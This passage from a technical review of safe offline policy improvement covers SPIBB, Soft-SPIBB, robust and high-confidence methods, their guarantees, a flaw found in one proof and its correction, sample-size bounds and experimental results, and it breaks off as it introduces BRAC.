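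Conservative policy iteration needs new data for every step and must be able to restart the process from chosen states. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that, on a 4×4 grid, it would need more trajectories for a single change of policy than their whole experiment covered. The idea is also hard to apply to a fixed log. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* that a uniform limit on the distance from the baseline is too conservative, because it applies equally where data are plentiful. If the limit instead applies to the distance from the latest policy, many small steps lead to the same policy as unconstrained optimization.

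Thomas and colleagues test a finished policy before releasing it. Their method uses a fifth of the recorded trajectories to find one promising candidate. It then computes the candidate's importance-weighted returns on the other four fifths and derives a lower bound on its true return that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the bound reaches a minimum the user chooses, such as the estimated return of the baseline, the method outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found". The split matters because testing two bad policies on the same data can double the chance that one of them passes by luck.

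When data are scarce, the candidate search tends to find a policy that does very well on the training trajectories but then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by searching only among mixtures of the baseline and other policies, choosing the proportions by cross-validation. Staying near the baseline therefore helps here too, by protecting against overfitting.

On mountain car, a standard control problem, the method approved an improved policy with 900 trajectories when it used the most cautious bound. With a bootstrap bound, which resamples the data and holds only approximately, it did so with as few as 50. It wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials, although $\delta$ allowed 5%. However, $\delta$ limits the risk of each update separately. Over $k$ updates, the bound on the chance of at least one bad policy rises to $k\delta$, as Thomas (2017) notes in *Errata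 for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, so ten updates at 5% could carry a risk of up to 50%. Like all importance sampling, the method also has trouble with problems that have long trajectories.

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. If the new policy is clearly better for common patients and doubtful for rare ones, the clinic may have to give up both changes. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, wanted to combine the two policies state by state. They estimate the transition probabilities from the log and consider the set $\Xi$ of all processes whose probabilities lie within a known error $e(s,a)$ of the estimate. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline:

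$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\; \big[J(\pi,\xi) - J(\pi_0,\xi)\big].$$

The baseline itself scores 0, so the solution cannot be worse than the baseline if the true process is in $\Xi$.

An example in their paper shows why the subtraction has to happen inside the minimum. In clinical terms, suppose the baseline and a new policy both refer patients to a specialist whose results are worth either 10 or −10, and the new policy first adds a guaranteed gain of 1. The new policy earns 11 or −9, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. A standard robust test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy. But both policies use the same specialist, so the new one is better by 1 whichever value the specialist's results have.

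This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm almost certainly does not exist. Even the inner minimization is NP-hard, because it has to find a single set of transition probabilities that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes no error in the transitions for the baseline's own actions. In their experiments, the baseline took one fixed action in each state, and the approximation improved on it even when the estimated model was poor. Laroche and colleagues object that many baselines give every action some probability. For such baselines, the assumption covers every action, and the method reduces to ordinary optimization in the estimated model.

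### Counting first, then optimizing

SPIBB builds on another result from Petrik and colleagues. Let $\hat M$ be the decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards are those observed in the log. The best policy for $\hat M$ falls short of the true optimum by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error $e(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. Optimizing in $\hat M$ is therefore safe if every pair has enough records, but a single unrecorded pair makes the bound useless. Every dataset that Laroche and colleagues used had at least one such pair.

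Their solution is to optimize only over the pairs that do have enough records. SPIBB takes the baseline to be the behavior policy, so $\pi_0 = \pi_b$, and works as follows:

1. Count the records $N(s,a)$ of each state-action pair.
2. Put every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records into a "bootstrapped set" $\mathfrak{B}$.
3. Estimate $\hat M$ from the log, and start with the baseline as the current policy.
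4. Compute the Q-function of the current policy in $\hat M$.
5. In each state, keep the baseline's probability for every action in $\mathfrak{B}$, and give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the clinic can choose among four treatments in some state, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The doctors give treatments A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the log contains 50, 30, 12 and 2 records of them. The estimated values are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. An unconstrained learner would always choose D in this state, although D's estimate is based on only two records. With $N_\wedge = 10$, two records are too few, so D is in the bootstrapped set and keeps its probability of 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to B, which has the highest estimated value of the remaining treatments, so the new policy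 is (0, 0.95, 0, 0.05).

Now suppose that the two patients did badly and D's estimated value is 0.1. SPIBB still gives D to 5% of patients, because the rule ignores the estimates for rare pairs in both directions. Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. They call the original algorithm $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and the variant $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, after the sets of policies that each one allows:

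$$\Pi_b = \{\pi : \pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \text{ if } (s,a) \in \mathfrak{B}\}, \qquad \Pi_{\le b} = \{\pi : \pi(a \mid s) \le \pi_b(a \mid s) \text{ if } (s,a) \in \mathfrak{B}\}.$$

The variant goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. It gives each rare action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-recorded action, which receives all the remaining probability. D keeps its 0.05 when its estimated value is high enough to put it first, but gets nothing when its estimate is low, because B then comes first and receives all the probability.

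| Treatment | Records | Value | Baseline | $\Pi_b$, either case | $\Pi_{\le b}$, D valued at 0.9 | $\Pi_{\le b}$, D valued at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The setting $N_\wedge$ determines how far SPIBB can move from the baseline. At $N_\wedge = 0$ it is ordinary optimization in the estimated model, and when $N_\wedge$ exceeds every count it reproduces the baseline. BCQ's settings span a similar range, but its simplified version for short lists of actions filters actions by how often the doctors choose them relative to their most common choice, while SPIBB uses the number of records. If the doctors choose a treatment 1% of the time in a state they have seen 10,000 times, there are about 100 records of it, and SPIBB may give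 it to every patient in that state. In a state they have seen only five times, SPIBB copies the doctors, even if they chose the same treatment every time.

SPIBB requires the baseline's probabilities, which is reasonable when the baseline is an existing computer system, such as a hand-written dialogue program. In many other applications, as Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, one can only estimate the baseline from its recorded actions. The threshold is also abrupt. If it is set at ten records, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for an action with nine records but can raise the probability to 1 once there are ten. Nadjahi and colleagues developed a softer version that permits small changes to the probabilities of uncertain actions.

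### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 says that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB converges to the policy in $\Pi_b$ with the highest return in the estimated process $\hat M$. Theorem 2 concerns the true process. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ satisfies $J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta$, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[J(\pi_{\text{new}},\hat M) - J(\pi_b,\hat M)\big],$$

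and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is an allowance for estimation error, and quadrupling $N_\wedge$ halves it. The bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It cannot be negative, because the baseline is itself a member of $\Pi_b$. If the predicted improvement exceeds the allowance, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

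This guarantee is possible even with little data on the rare pairs because the proof treats the rare actions as part of the environment. Every policy in $\Pi_b$ takes them with the baseline's probabilities, so it can only choose among well-recorded actions. Laroche and colleagues therefore rewrite the process in terms of longer steps. Each step begins with a well-recorded action and includes any rare actions the patient then receives under the baseline's probabilities. It ends when a well-recorded action is due and the policy can choose again.

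Every longer step begins with a pair that has at least $N_\wedge$ records. Since the baseline produced the log, the records that follow show what happens when the baseline handles the rare actions, which is exactly what the new policy will do too. A standard concentration inequality then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated outcome probabilities of every longer step differ from the true ones by at most

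$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

in total. An error of this size at each step can change the return of any policy in $\Pi_b$ by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the estimate is too high by this amount for the new policy and too low by the same amount for the baseline, which gives the factor of 4.

The argument requires the new policy to take rare actions exactly as often as the baseline does. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB can take them less often, so it keeps the convergence result but loses the safety guarantee. In the example, treatment D might really be worth 0.9, and the two patients who did badly might have been unlucky. Dropping D would then be a mistake, but it would lower the policy's true value in that state only from 0.615 to 0.6. The opposite mistake is much worse. If D is really worth 0.1 and a learner gives it to everyone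 because two patients were lucky, the value falls to 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the baseline. Both versions of SPIBB rule this out. Competent doctors also tend to have good reasons for avoiding a treatment, so a rare action that looks bad usually is bad. In most of the experiments, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB was safer and performed better than the version with the guarantee.

Theorem 3 concerns a version of SPIBB that never builds the estimated process. It fits a Q-function to the recorded transitions with the target

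$$r + \gamma \sum_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathfrak{B}} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a') \;+\; \gamma \Big(\sum_{a' :\, (s',a') \notin \mathfrak{B}} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\Big) \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \notin \mathfrak{B}} Q(s',a').$$

If the next state is the one in the example, with D valued at 0.9, an ordinary Q-learning target would value that state at 0.9. The SPIBB target values it at $0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.615$, so the doubtful estimate for D has a weight of only 5%. By the theorem, with finitely many states and actions, these backups have a unique solution, which is the Q-function of the policy that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB finds. The backups make it possible to use SPIBB with a neural network.

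Theorem 2 has little bearing on the experiments, because it requires far more records per pair than the thresholds Laroche and colleagues used, mostly between 5 and 20. Whether SPIBB is safe at such settings is an empirical question.

### The worst runs on a small grid

A method that does well on average can still produce a terrible policy from an unlucky dataset. Laroche and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment 100,000 times, with a new random dataset each time, and reported both the overall mean and the mean over the worst 1% of runs.

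The first environment is a 5×5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the top right. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 75%, in the opposite direction with probability 5%, and to each side with probability 10%. With a discount factor of 0.95, an optimal policy's return of 0.6 corresponds to arriving after about 10 steps, and the baseline's return of 0.4 corresponds to about 18 steps. The datasets range from 10 to 10,000 trajectories.

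They compared SPIBB with four other methods:

- Basic RL finds the best policy for the estimated process, with no safeguard.
- High-confidence policy improvement is the method of Thomas and colleagues.
- Robust MDP picks the policy with the best worst-case return over the set $\Xi$.
- Reward-adjusted MDP, also from Petrik and colleagues, subtracts a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from the reward, which makes rarely recorded actions less attractive.

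Basic RL improved on the baseline on average but stayed well below the optimum, and its performance did not rise steadily with dataset size. Its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs and tied for the best average performance. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB was slightly behind on both measures and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and 10 trajectories. With $N_\wedge = 20$, both SPIBB variants were more conservative on small datasets and still came close to the optimum on large ones.

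Basic RL can fail even on large datasets because the baseline takes some actions very rarely. Although the grid has only 100 state-action pairs, a large dataset may include only one or two records of some of them. Suppose the log contains a single record of a move away from the goal, and the agent happened to slip in the opposite direction. In the estimated process, this action always brings the agent closer to the goal, so it looks better than the correct action, which works only 75% of the time. Each such record has a 5% chance of causing this error, so if 20 such moves are each recorded once, the chance of at least one error is 64%.

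More data can make matters worse for a while, as in Liu and colleagues' small problems. Laroche and colleagues gave state-action pairs missing from the data the lowest possible value, so Basic RL avoids an action until it first appears in the data, and that first result may be a fluke. Microsoft's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares pursuing such flukes to learning programs exploiting glitches in video games, except that here the glitches exist only in the estimated model.

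Robust MDP, which maximizes the worst-case return, did worse than Basic RL. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and the estimates reliable, instead of heading for the goal. Maximizing the worst-case return alone can favor staying in a well-sampled area over following a baseline that already succeeds. A safety test is meant to reject such policies and return the baseline instead, but it rejected every policy in these experiments, so Laroche and colleagues reported the results without it.

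Reward-adjusted MDP matched $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB on average when $\kappa$ was 0.003. At 0.004 it was too conservative to approach the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL. In theory, $\kappa$ should be about 100 for this problem, more than 30,000 times the value that worked. Even at 0.003, the method's worst runs on small datasets fell below the baseline. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but improved only modestly on the baseline. Its best setting used a confidence level of just 10%, so it offered almost no formal guarantee.

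### Weak baselines, strong baselines and random data

If Basic RL does badly because some actions are rare in the data, it should do better when every action appears reasonably often. Laroche and colleagues tested this by collecting data on the same grid with a random policy, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. Basic RL improved steadily with more data and was safe from 100 trajectories on. Kumar and colleagues' unconstrained algorithm had also done well on random data.

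With randomly collected data, SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, although the proof of Theorem 2 requires data from the baseline. It was not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a threshold of 10 or less. $\Pi_b$ did slightly better than $\Pi_{\le b}$, a reversal that Laroche and colleagues attribute to the source of the data. An action that is rare in baseline data is usually one the baseline considers poor, but in random data it is rare only by chance, so a low estimate from a few records is weaker grounds for dropping it.

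Another experiment varied the quality of the baseline. Each run generated a new random problem with 50 states (the paper's appendix gives 25) and four actions, each leading to one of four possible next states. The only reward was for reaching the state hardest to reach. The researchers built baselines whose returns lay between 10% and 90% of the way from a random policy's return to an optimal policy's.

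With the weakest baseline, Basic RL and reward-adjusted MDP performed best, both on average and in the worst runs. That baseline is nearly random, so almost any change improves on it, and copying it misses easy improvements. SPIBB caught up only on the larger datasets. With the strongest baseline, the four methods were fairly close on average, with $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB first and Basic RL last, but only the two versions of SPIBB were safe in the worst 1% of runs. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB with $N_\wedge = 10$ was safe for every baseline and dataset size, while reward-adjusted MDP was unsafe for good baselines and for small datasets.

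"Safe" here allows for small losses. Laroche and colleagues measure performance relative to the gap between the baseline and the optimum, and they consider a score of −0.5 good when the baseline is strong. For a baseline 90% of the way to the optimum, that score means falling to 85%. They note that Theorem 2 allows for such a loss, since it guarantees only that the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline.

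### A helicopter with too many states to count

The last experiment replaced the table with a neural network. A simulated helicopter starts near one corner of a square with a random velocity. At each step it has nine actions, because it can accelerate forwards, backwards or not at all along each of two axes. Random noise disturbs its position and velocity. The episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast, or between −1 and 10 if it leaves the square, depending on how close it is to the opposite corner. The researchers trained the baseline with DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm that uses a neural network. They stopped training early and made the baseline's choices partly random.

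Since no exact combination of position and velocity recurs, every count would be 0 or 1. Laroche and colleagues used a "pseudo-count" instead. Each recorded transition with the same action adds $\max(0, 1-d)$ to the count, where $d$ is the distance between the recorded state and the current one. SPIBB-DQN trains a DQN on the target in Theorem 3, using pseudo-counts to decide which state-action pairs are in the bootstrapped set.

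The experiment used 20 datasets at each of three sizes, from 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, with 15 training runs on each dataset. Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, with a mean return of about −0.5 on the smallest datasets, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible return. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more. With a threshold of at least 8, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs. Reward-adjusted learning improved slightly on DQN but stayed far below the baseline at every setting tested.

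Part of DQN's problem was that it was unreliable. In a preliminary test with a single dataset, its results depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the order of the training data. DQN averaged 1.7 on that dataset, so a researcher who tried only that dataset and a few lucky seeds could have concluded that DQN worked. SPIBB-DQN's results on the same dataset were stable when the threshold was 4 or more.

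Laroche and colleagues also varied the noise in the simulator while keeping the same baseline. With less noise, the baseline performed better and SPIBB-DQN had less room to improve on it. With more noise, no policy could steer accurately towards the corner, but SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline safely.

None of the three theorems covers SPIBB-DQN, because they all assume finitely many states and exact counts. The safety of SPIBB-DQN depends on whether the pseudo-count is low in unfamiliar situations. Laroche and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which nearby states behave alike, so that straight-line distance is a sensible measure of similarity. It is much less clear which earlier patients should count as similar when the state is a patient's medical history.

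## How much data a safe-improvement guarantee needs

SPIBB's experiments let the new policy favor an action once it had between 5 and 20 records. The theory asks for millions. Optimizing in the estimated process needs no safeguard if every state-action pair has enough records, and Laroche and colleagues put the number at

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

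for a loss of at most $\zeta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their 5×5 grid has 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest possible return of 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the condition becomes

$$N = \frac{8 \times 1^2}{0.1^2 \times 0.05^2}\,\ln\frac{2 \times 25 \times 4 \times 2^{25}}{0.05} = 320{,}000 \times 25.6 \approx 8.2 \text{ million}.$$

Over all 100 state-action pairs, that comes to at least 820 million transitions. The largest datasets in the experiments had roughly 200,000.

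SPIBB's own theorem requires more samples of each state-action pair where the policy departs from the baseline. Ignoring the improvement that the estimated model predicts, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a threshold $N_\wedge$ of 32.8 million. The extra factor of four comes from a loose step in the proof, which Laroche and colleagues suspect could be tightened. At the threshold of 20 used in the experiments, the theorem allows a loss of up to 128. The baseline's return is 0.4 and no policy can earn less than 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing until the threshold passes about 2 million.

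Most of the 8.2 million comes from the tolerance and the horizon. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a tolerance of 0.1 contributes a factor of $1/0.1^2 = 100$. Errors also accumulate over an effective horizon of 20 steps, which contributes another factor of $20^2 = 400$.

The logarithm contributes 25.6, of which 17.3 comes from the term $2^{|S|}$. This term appears because the proof must bound the error in all the next-state probabilities at once. It bounds the chance of a large error for every possible set of next states, then adds up these chances. With 25 states there are $2^{25}$ sets, about 34 million. Without this term, the guarantee would still require about 2.7 million records per pair.

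### Turning each transition into yes-or-no questions

The term $2^{|S|}$ allows for an action that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this term by splitting each transition into a series of steps with two outcomes each. Suppose a patient's blood pressure can end up in range, high or low. The first step determines whether it is in range and, if it is not, the second determines whether it is high. A record of a patient with high pressure counts as a "no" at the first step and a "yes" at the second. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original transition probability, so every policy keeps its value.

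The split adds no information and is used only in the proof, so SPIBB never has to carry it out. It creates up to $|S|^2|A|$ states, but each action now has at most two outcomes. The logarithmic term becomes $\log(8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta)$, which grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the number of states. A second version of the bound also replaces the general inequality for probability distributions with one for a single unknown probability. This version starts from a uniform prior and computes the interval width needed to contain the true value with the required confidence.

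For the grid, with $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formulas give:

| Condition | Records needed per pair |
|---|---|
| No safeguard, all pairs well recorded | 8.2 million |
| SPIBB, original theorem | 32.8 million |
| SPIBB, two-outcome steps | 18.3 million |
| SPIBB, two-outcome steps and the interval bound | about 13 million |
| Thresholds in the original experiments | mostly 5 to 20 |

The gain is larger in larger problems. With four actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the two-outcome bound is lower than the original by a factor of about 5 at 100 states and 34 at 1,000 states. With few states and many actions, the original bound can be smaller. The two-outcome bound does not change the factors for tolerance and horizon, and Wienhöft and colleagues call the resulting numbers infeasible in practice.

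They therefore tested the bounds indirectly. They picked a practical threshold for SPIBB, computed the loss that the original theorem allows at that threshold, and found the lower thresholds at which the new bounds allow the same loss. Then they ran SPIBB with each threshold on 1,000 datasets of each size. On the grid, SPIBB with the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as it needed with the original threshold. But at thresholds this low, the allowed loss far exceeds any possible return, so the experiment leaves open whether anyone can rely on the guarantee.

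### Pooling records that share a cause

Another way to reach a threshold is to combine records from different state-action pairs. On a slippery grid, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell, yet SPIBB estimates it separately for each cell and direction. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, assume that the user knows which transitions have the same probability, but not its value. Their version of SPIBB pools the records of all state-action pairs whose outcomes follow the same set of probabilities.

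The nine inner cells of the 5×5 grid have 36 state-action pairs. If slipping works identically in all of them, two records of each pair give a pooled count of 72, well above a threshold of 20. The safety proof still holds because pooling only merges repetitions of the same random experiment. However, the method pools pairs only when all their outcome probabilities match, so it keeps records separate for two actions that share one probability but differ in the others.

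Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. They compute each state's value twice, first as if chance always produced the worst possible outcome and then as if it always produced the best. If an action's best case is worse than another action's worst case, no optimal policy takes it. These bounds can be very wide. On the SPIBB grid, where the agent may slip in any direction, the worst case is that it never reaches the goal, so the comparison would remove nothing. A variant that needs more computation passes the formulas for the probabilities to an automated solver, which can rule out more actions.

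Engelen and colleagues report that, in tests on five small problems, the combined techniques made safe policy improvement several orders of magnitude more data-efficient. That is a much larger gain than better inequalities have produced, but it requires knowledge that the log doesn't contain. For example, a clinic would have to know that two groups of patients respond to a drug with exactly the same probabilities. If the clinic were wrong, the estimate would be off for both groups, even though the pooled count would make it seem reliable.

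### A budget for change instead of a cut-off

Soft-SPIBB, the softer version that Nadjahi and colleagues developed, replaces SPIBB's threshold with a budget $\epsilon$ for each state and charges for every change of probability according to how uncertain the action is:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The error function $e(s,a)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. SPIBB is the special case in which $e(s,a)$ is infinite for rare actions and has the same finite value for all others.

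In the SPIBB example, treatments A, B, C and D have 50, 30, 12 and 2 records, baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and estimated values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. If the charge is exactly $1/\sqrt{N}$, moving patients from A to D uses 2.6 times as much of the budget as moving the same number from A to B. With a budget of 0.2, the best policy takes everyone off A and gives B to 73% of patients, C to 15% and D to 12%, whereas SPIBB kept D at 5%.

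Solving this problem exactly requires a linear program in every state. Nadjahi and colleagues mostly used a faster approximation, which repeatedly moves probability from the worst action to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error. On random problems with a strong baseline, the approximation beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It became slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories. In the helicopter task, it also outperformed SPIBB and was less sensitive to its settings.

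Two theorems were meant to explain this safety. The first covers "advantageous" policies, whose actions in every state have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, according to the baseline's estimated Q-function. Such a policy loses at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm meets this condition if it stops after one round of policy improvement. In the experiments, however, stopping early made it no safer and kept it from approaching the optimum on large datasets.

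The second theorem covers the full algorithm, but its bound is much weaker and it also assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. Specifically, the error at the next state-action pair must on average be at most $\kappa$ times the error at the current one, for some $\kappa < 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\kappa = 1$, the first theorem allows a loss of $20\,\epsilon V_{\max}$, while the corresponding term in the second is $15{,}600\,\epsilon V_{\max}$.

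### The flaw in the proof and its correction

The extra assumption fails in very simple problems. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) consider a state with one action that leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. If the log contains $N$ visits to the first state, each final state has about $N/n$. Error scales with one over the square root of the number of visits, so the average error at the final states is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times the error at the first state. The assumption fails whenever $\sqrt{n} > 1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For any discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough.

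Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems from the original experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they never found a baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption. The second theorem therefore doesn't support the algorithm that people would use in practice.

They found a gap in the first theorem as well. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent observations, to a Q-function computed from the estimated process. That Q-function is not such an average. Their corrected version estimates the baseline's Q-function directly, by averaging the returns that followed each recorded state-action pair. The new policy must be advantageous according to these averages. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is then at most

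$$\frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $G_{\max}$ bounds the size of any single return, not merely of an expected one. The returns for each pair must also be independent, which they are not if they come from overlapping stretches of one long trajectory.

The corrected algorithm enforces the advantage condition with a second budget, and it did almost as well as the original approximation on random problems and on a river task called Wet Chicken. A heuristic variant that counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget did better than both, just as the relaxed version of SPIBB had often beaten the version with a guarantee. But the best settings for all three used $\delta = 1$, and at that value even the corrected theorem is only guaranteed to hold with probability at least zero.

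The same experiments compared methods that restrict the policy with methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. Lowering the estimates generally gave better average performance, especially with plenty of data. Restricting the policy gave better results in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce.

### What a valid guarantee buys

Scholl and colleagues then asked what happens when one chooses the settings to make the guarantee meaningful. Their test problem was Wet Chicken, in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall and earns more the closer it gets, but returns to the start if it goes over the edge. The problem has 25 positions and five actions. The optimal policy scores 43.1, a random policy 20.7, and the baseline in this test 29.5.

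They wanted to guarantee a loss of no more than 8 points. For SPIBB, they calculated a threshold of about 1.8 million records per state-action pair (the formula gives nearer 2.1 million at $\delta = 0.05$). They left SPIBB out of the test because it would only have returned the baseline with a log of any reasonable size. The corrected Soft-SPIBB reaches the same guarantee with $\epsilon = 0.01$, whatever the size of the log, because its budget allows very little change when there is little data.

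They ran it with two error functions. One is based on Hoeffding's inequality, and the other also uses the observed variance of the returns, so it needs fewer records when returns vary less. A third method, DUIPI, subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. Its bound is approximate because it ignores correlations between errors and assumes they follow a normal distribution. The table shows the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

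| Steps in the log | Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB, variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

For both versions of Soft-SPIBB, the guaranteed score was 21.5 throughout, less than a point above what a random policy earns. Halving the budget raised the guaranteed score to 25.5, but the two versions' actual scores at a million steps fell to 30.9 and 33.2. No run of any method violated its bound, which suggests that the bounds are too loose. The problem is very small, so a million steps provides an average of 8,000 per state-action pair.

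### When nobody wrote the baseline down

When the baseline's probabilities are unknown, as they are for a hospital's doctors, Simão and colleagues use the observed frequencies instead. In a state with no records, the estimated baseline picks actions at random.

They prove that any safe-improvement algorithm keeps its guarantee under this substitution, with an additional loss of up to

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

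where $N$ is now the number of trajectories and the chance of failure rises by $2\delta'$. Long trajectories don't help, because the states within one trajectory depend on each other. One step of the proof is informal: it argues that the estimated baseline must resemble the data at least as closely as it would resemble a fresh dataset, but does not derive this.

No setting of the algorithm can reduce the additional loss. Otherwise, we could give the algorithm an empty log, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and get back a policy at least as good. On the 5×5 grid, keeping this loss to 0.1 with $\delta' = 0.05$ would take about 25 million trajectories.

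The experiments were again far more encouraging than the bound. On small random problems, the estimated baseline gave slightly better results on average than the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate can help, because the learner can steer towards states where the estimate happens to favor good actions.

On the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues had to clone the baseline. One clone was a neural network, and the other used how often each action was taken in nearby recorded states. Both performed worse than the true baseline, whose average return was 2.27. The table gives the average return of the improved policies and, in brackets, the share of 1,000 runs that beat the true baseline.

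| Baseline supplied | SPIBB, 3,000 transitions | Soft-SPIBB, 3,000 | SPIBB, 10,000 | Soft-SPIBB, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 2.85 (92.8%) | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.34 (99.2%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Neural clone | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.48 (76.0%) | 2.97 (97.3%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Nearby frequencies | 2.23 (51.4%) | 2.66 (78.5%) | 2.75 (93.0%) | 3.45 (98.0%) |

With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB performs almost as well with a cloned baseline as with the real one. With 3,000, SPIBB with a cloned baseline beats the real baseline in only slightly more than half of runs, because the clone is a poor imitation and much of the improvement only makes up for its faults. Ordinary deep Q-learning did far worse, beating the baseline in 0.1% of runs on the smaller datasets and 7.6% on the larger ones.

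### Beyond a fixed log and a small table

All of these proofs, like SPIBB's own, assume finitely many states. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends safe policy improvement to online deep learning, restricting each update to a neighborhood of the current policy. This resembles conservative policy iteration more than SPIBB, since the reference policy changes with every update and the learner can gather new data between updates. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) is closer to SPIBB's rule because its policy can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline.

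A policy can satisfy a guarantee about return by matching the baseline on average and still occasionally enter a state that must never occur, such as a fatal drug combination. Shielding addresses this risk separately by blocking any action that could lead to such a state, however high the action's estimated value.

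## BRAC: a penalty for departing from recorded behavior

Counting records works only where states and actions recur. Behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC) doesn't use counts. It lets the policy take any action but penalizes it more the further it departs from the recorded behavior. Wu and colleagues built BRAC as a framework that reproduces BEAR and BCQ under particular settings, which let them change one component at a time and measure the effect. They found that most of the refinements in those two methods mattered little.

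### Penalizing value or only the actor

BRAC subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ becomes

$$V_D^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t - \alpha\, D(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \pi_b(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is a divergence, such as KL, and $\alpha$ is the price of departing. Write $\hat D(s)$ for an estimate of the divergence in state $s$ from sampled actions. The critic minimizes

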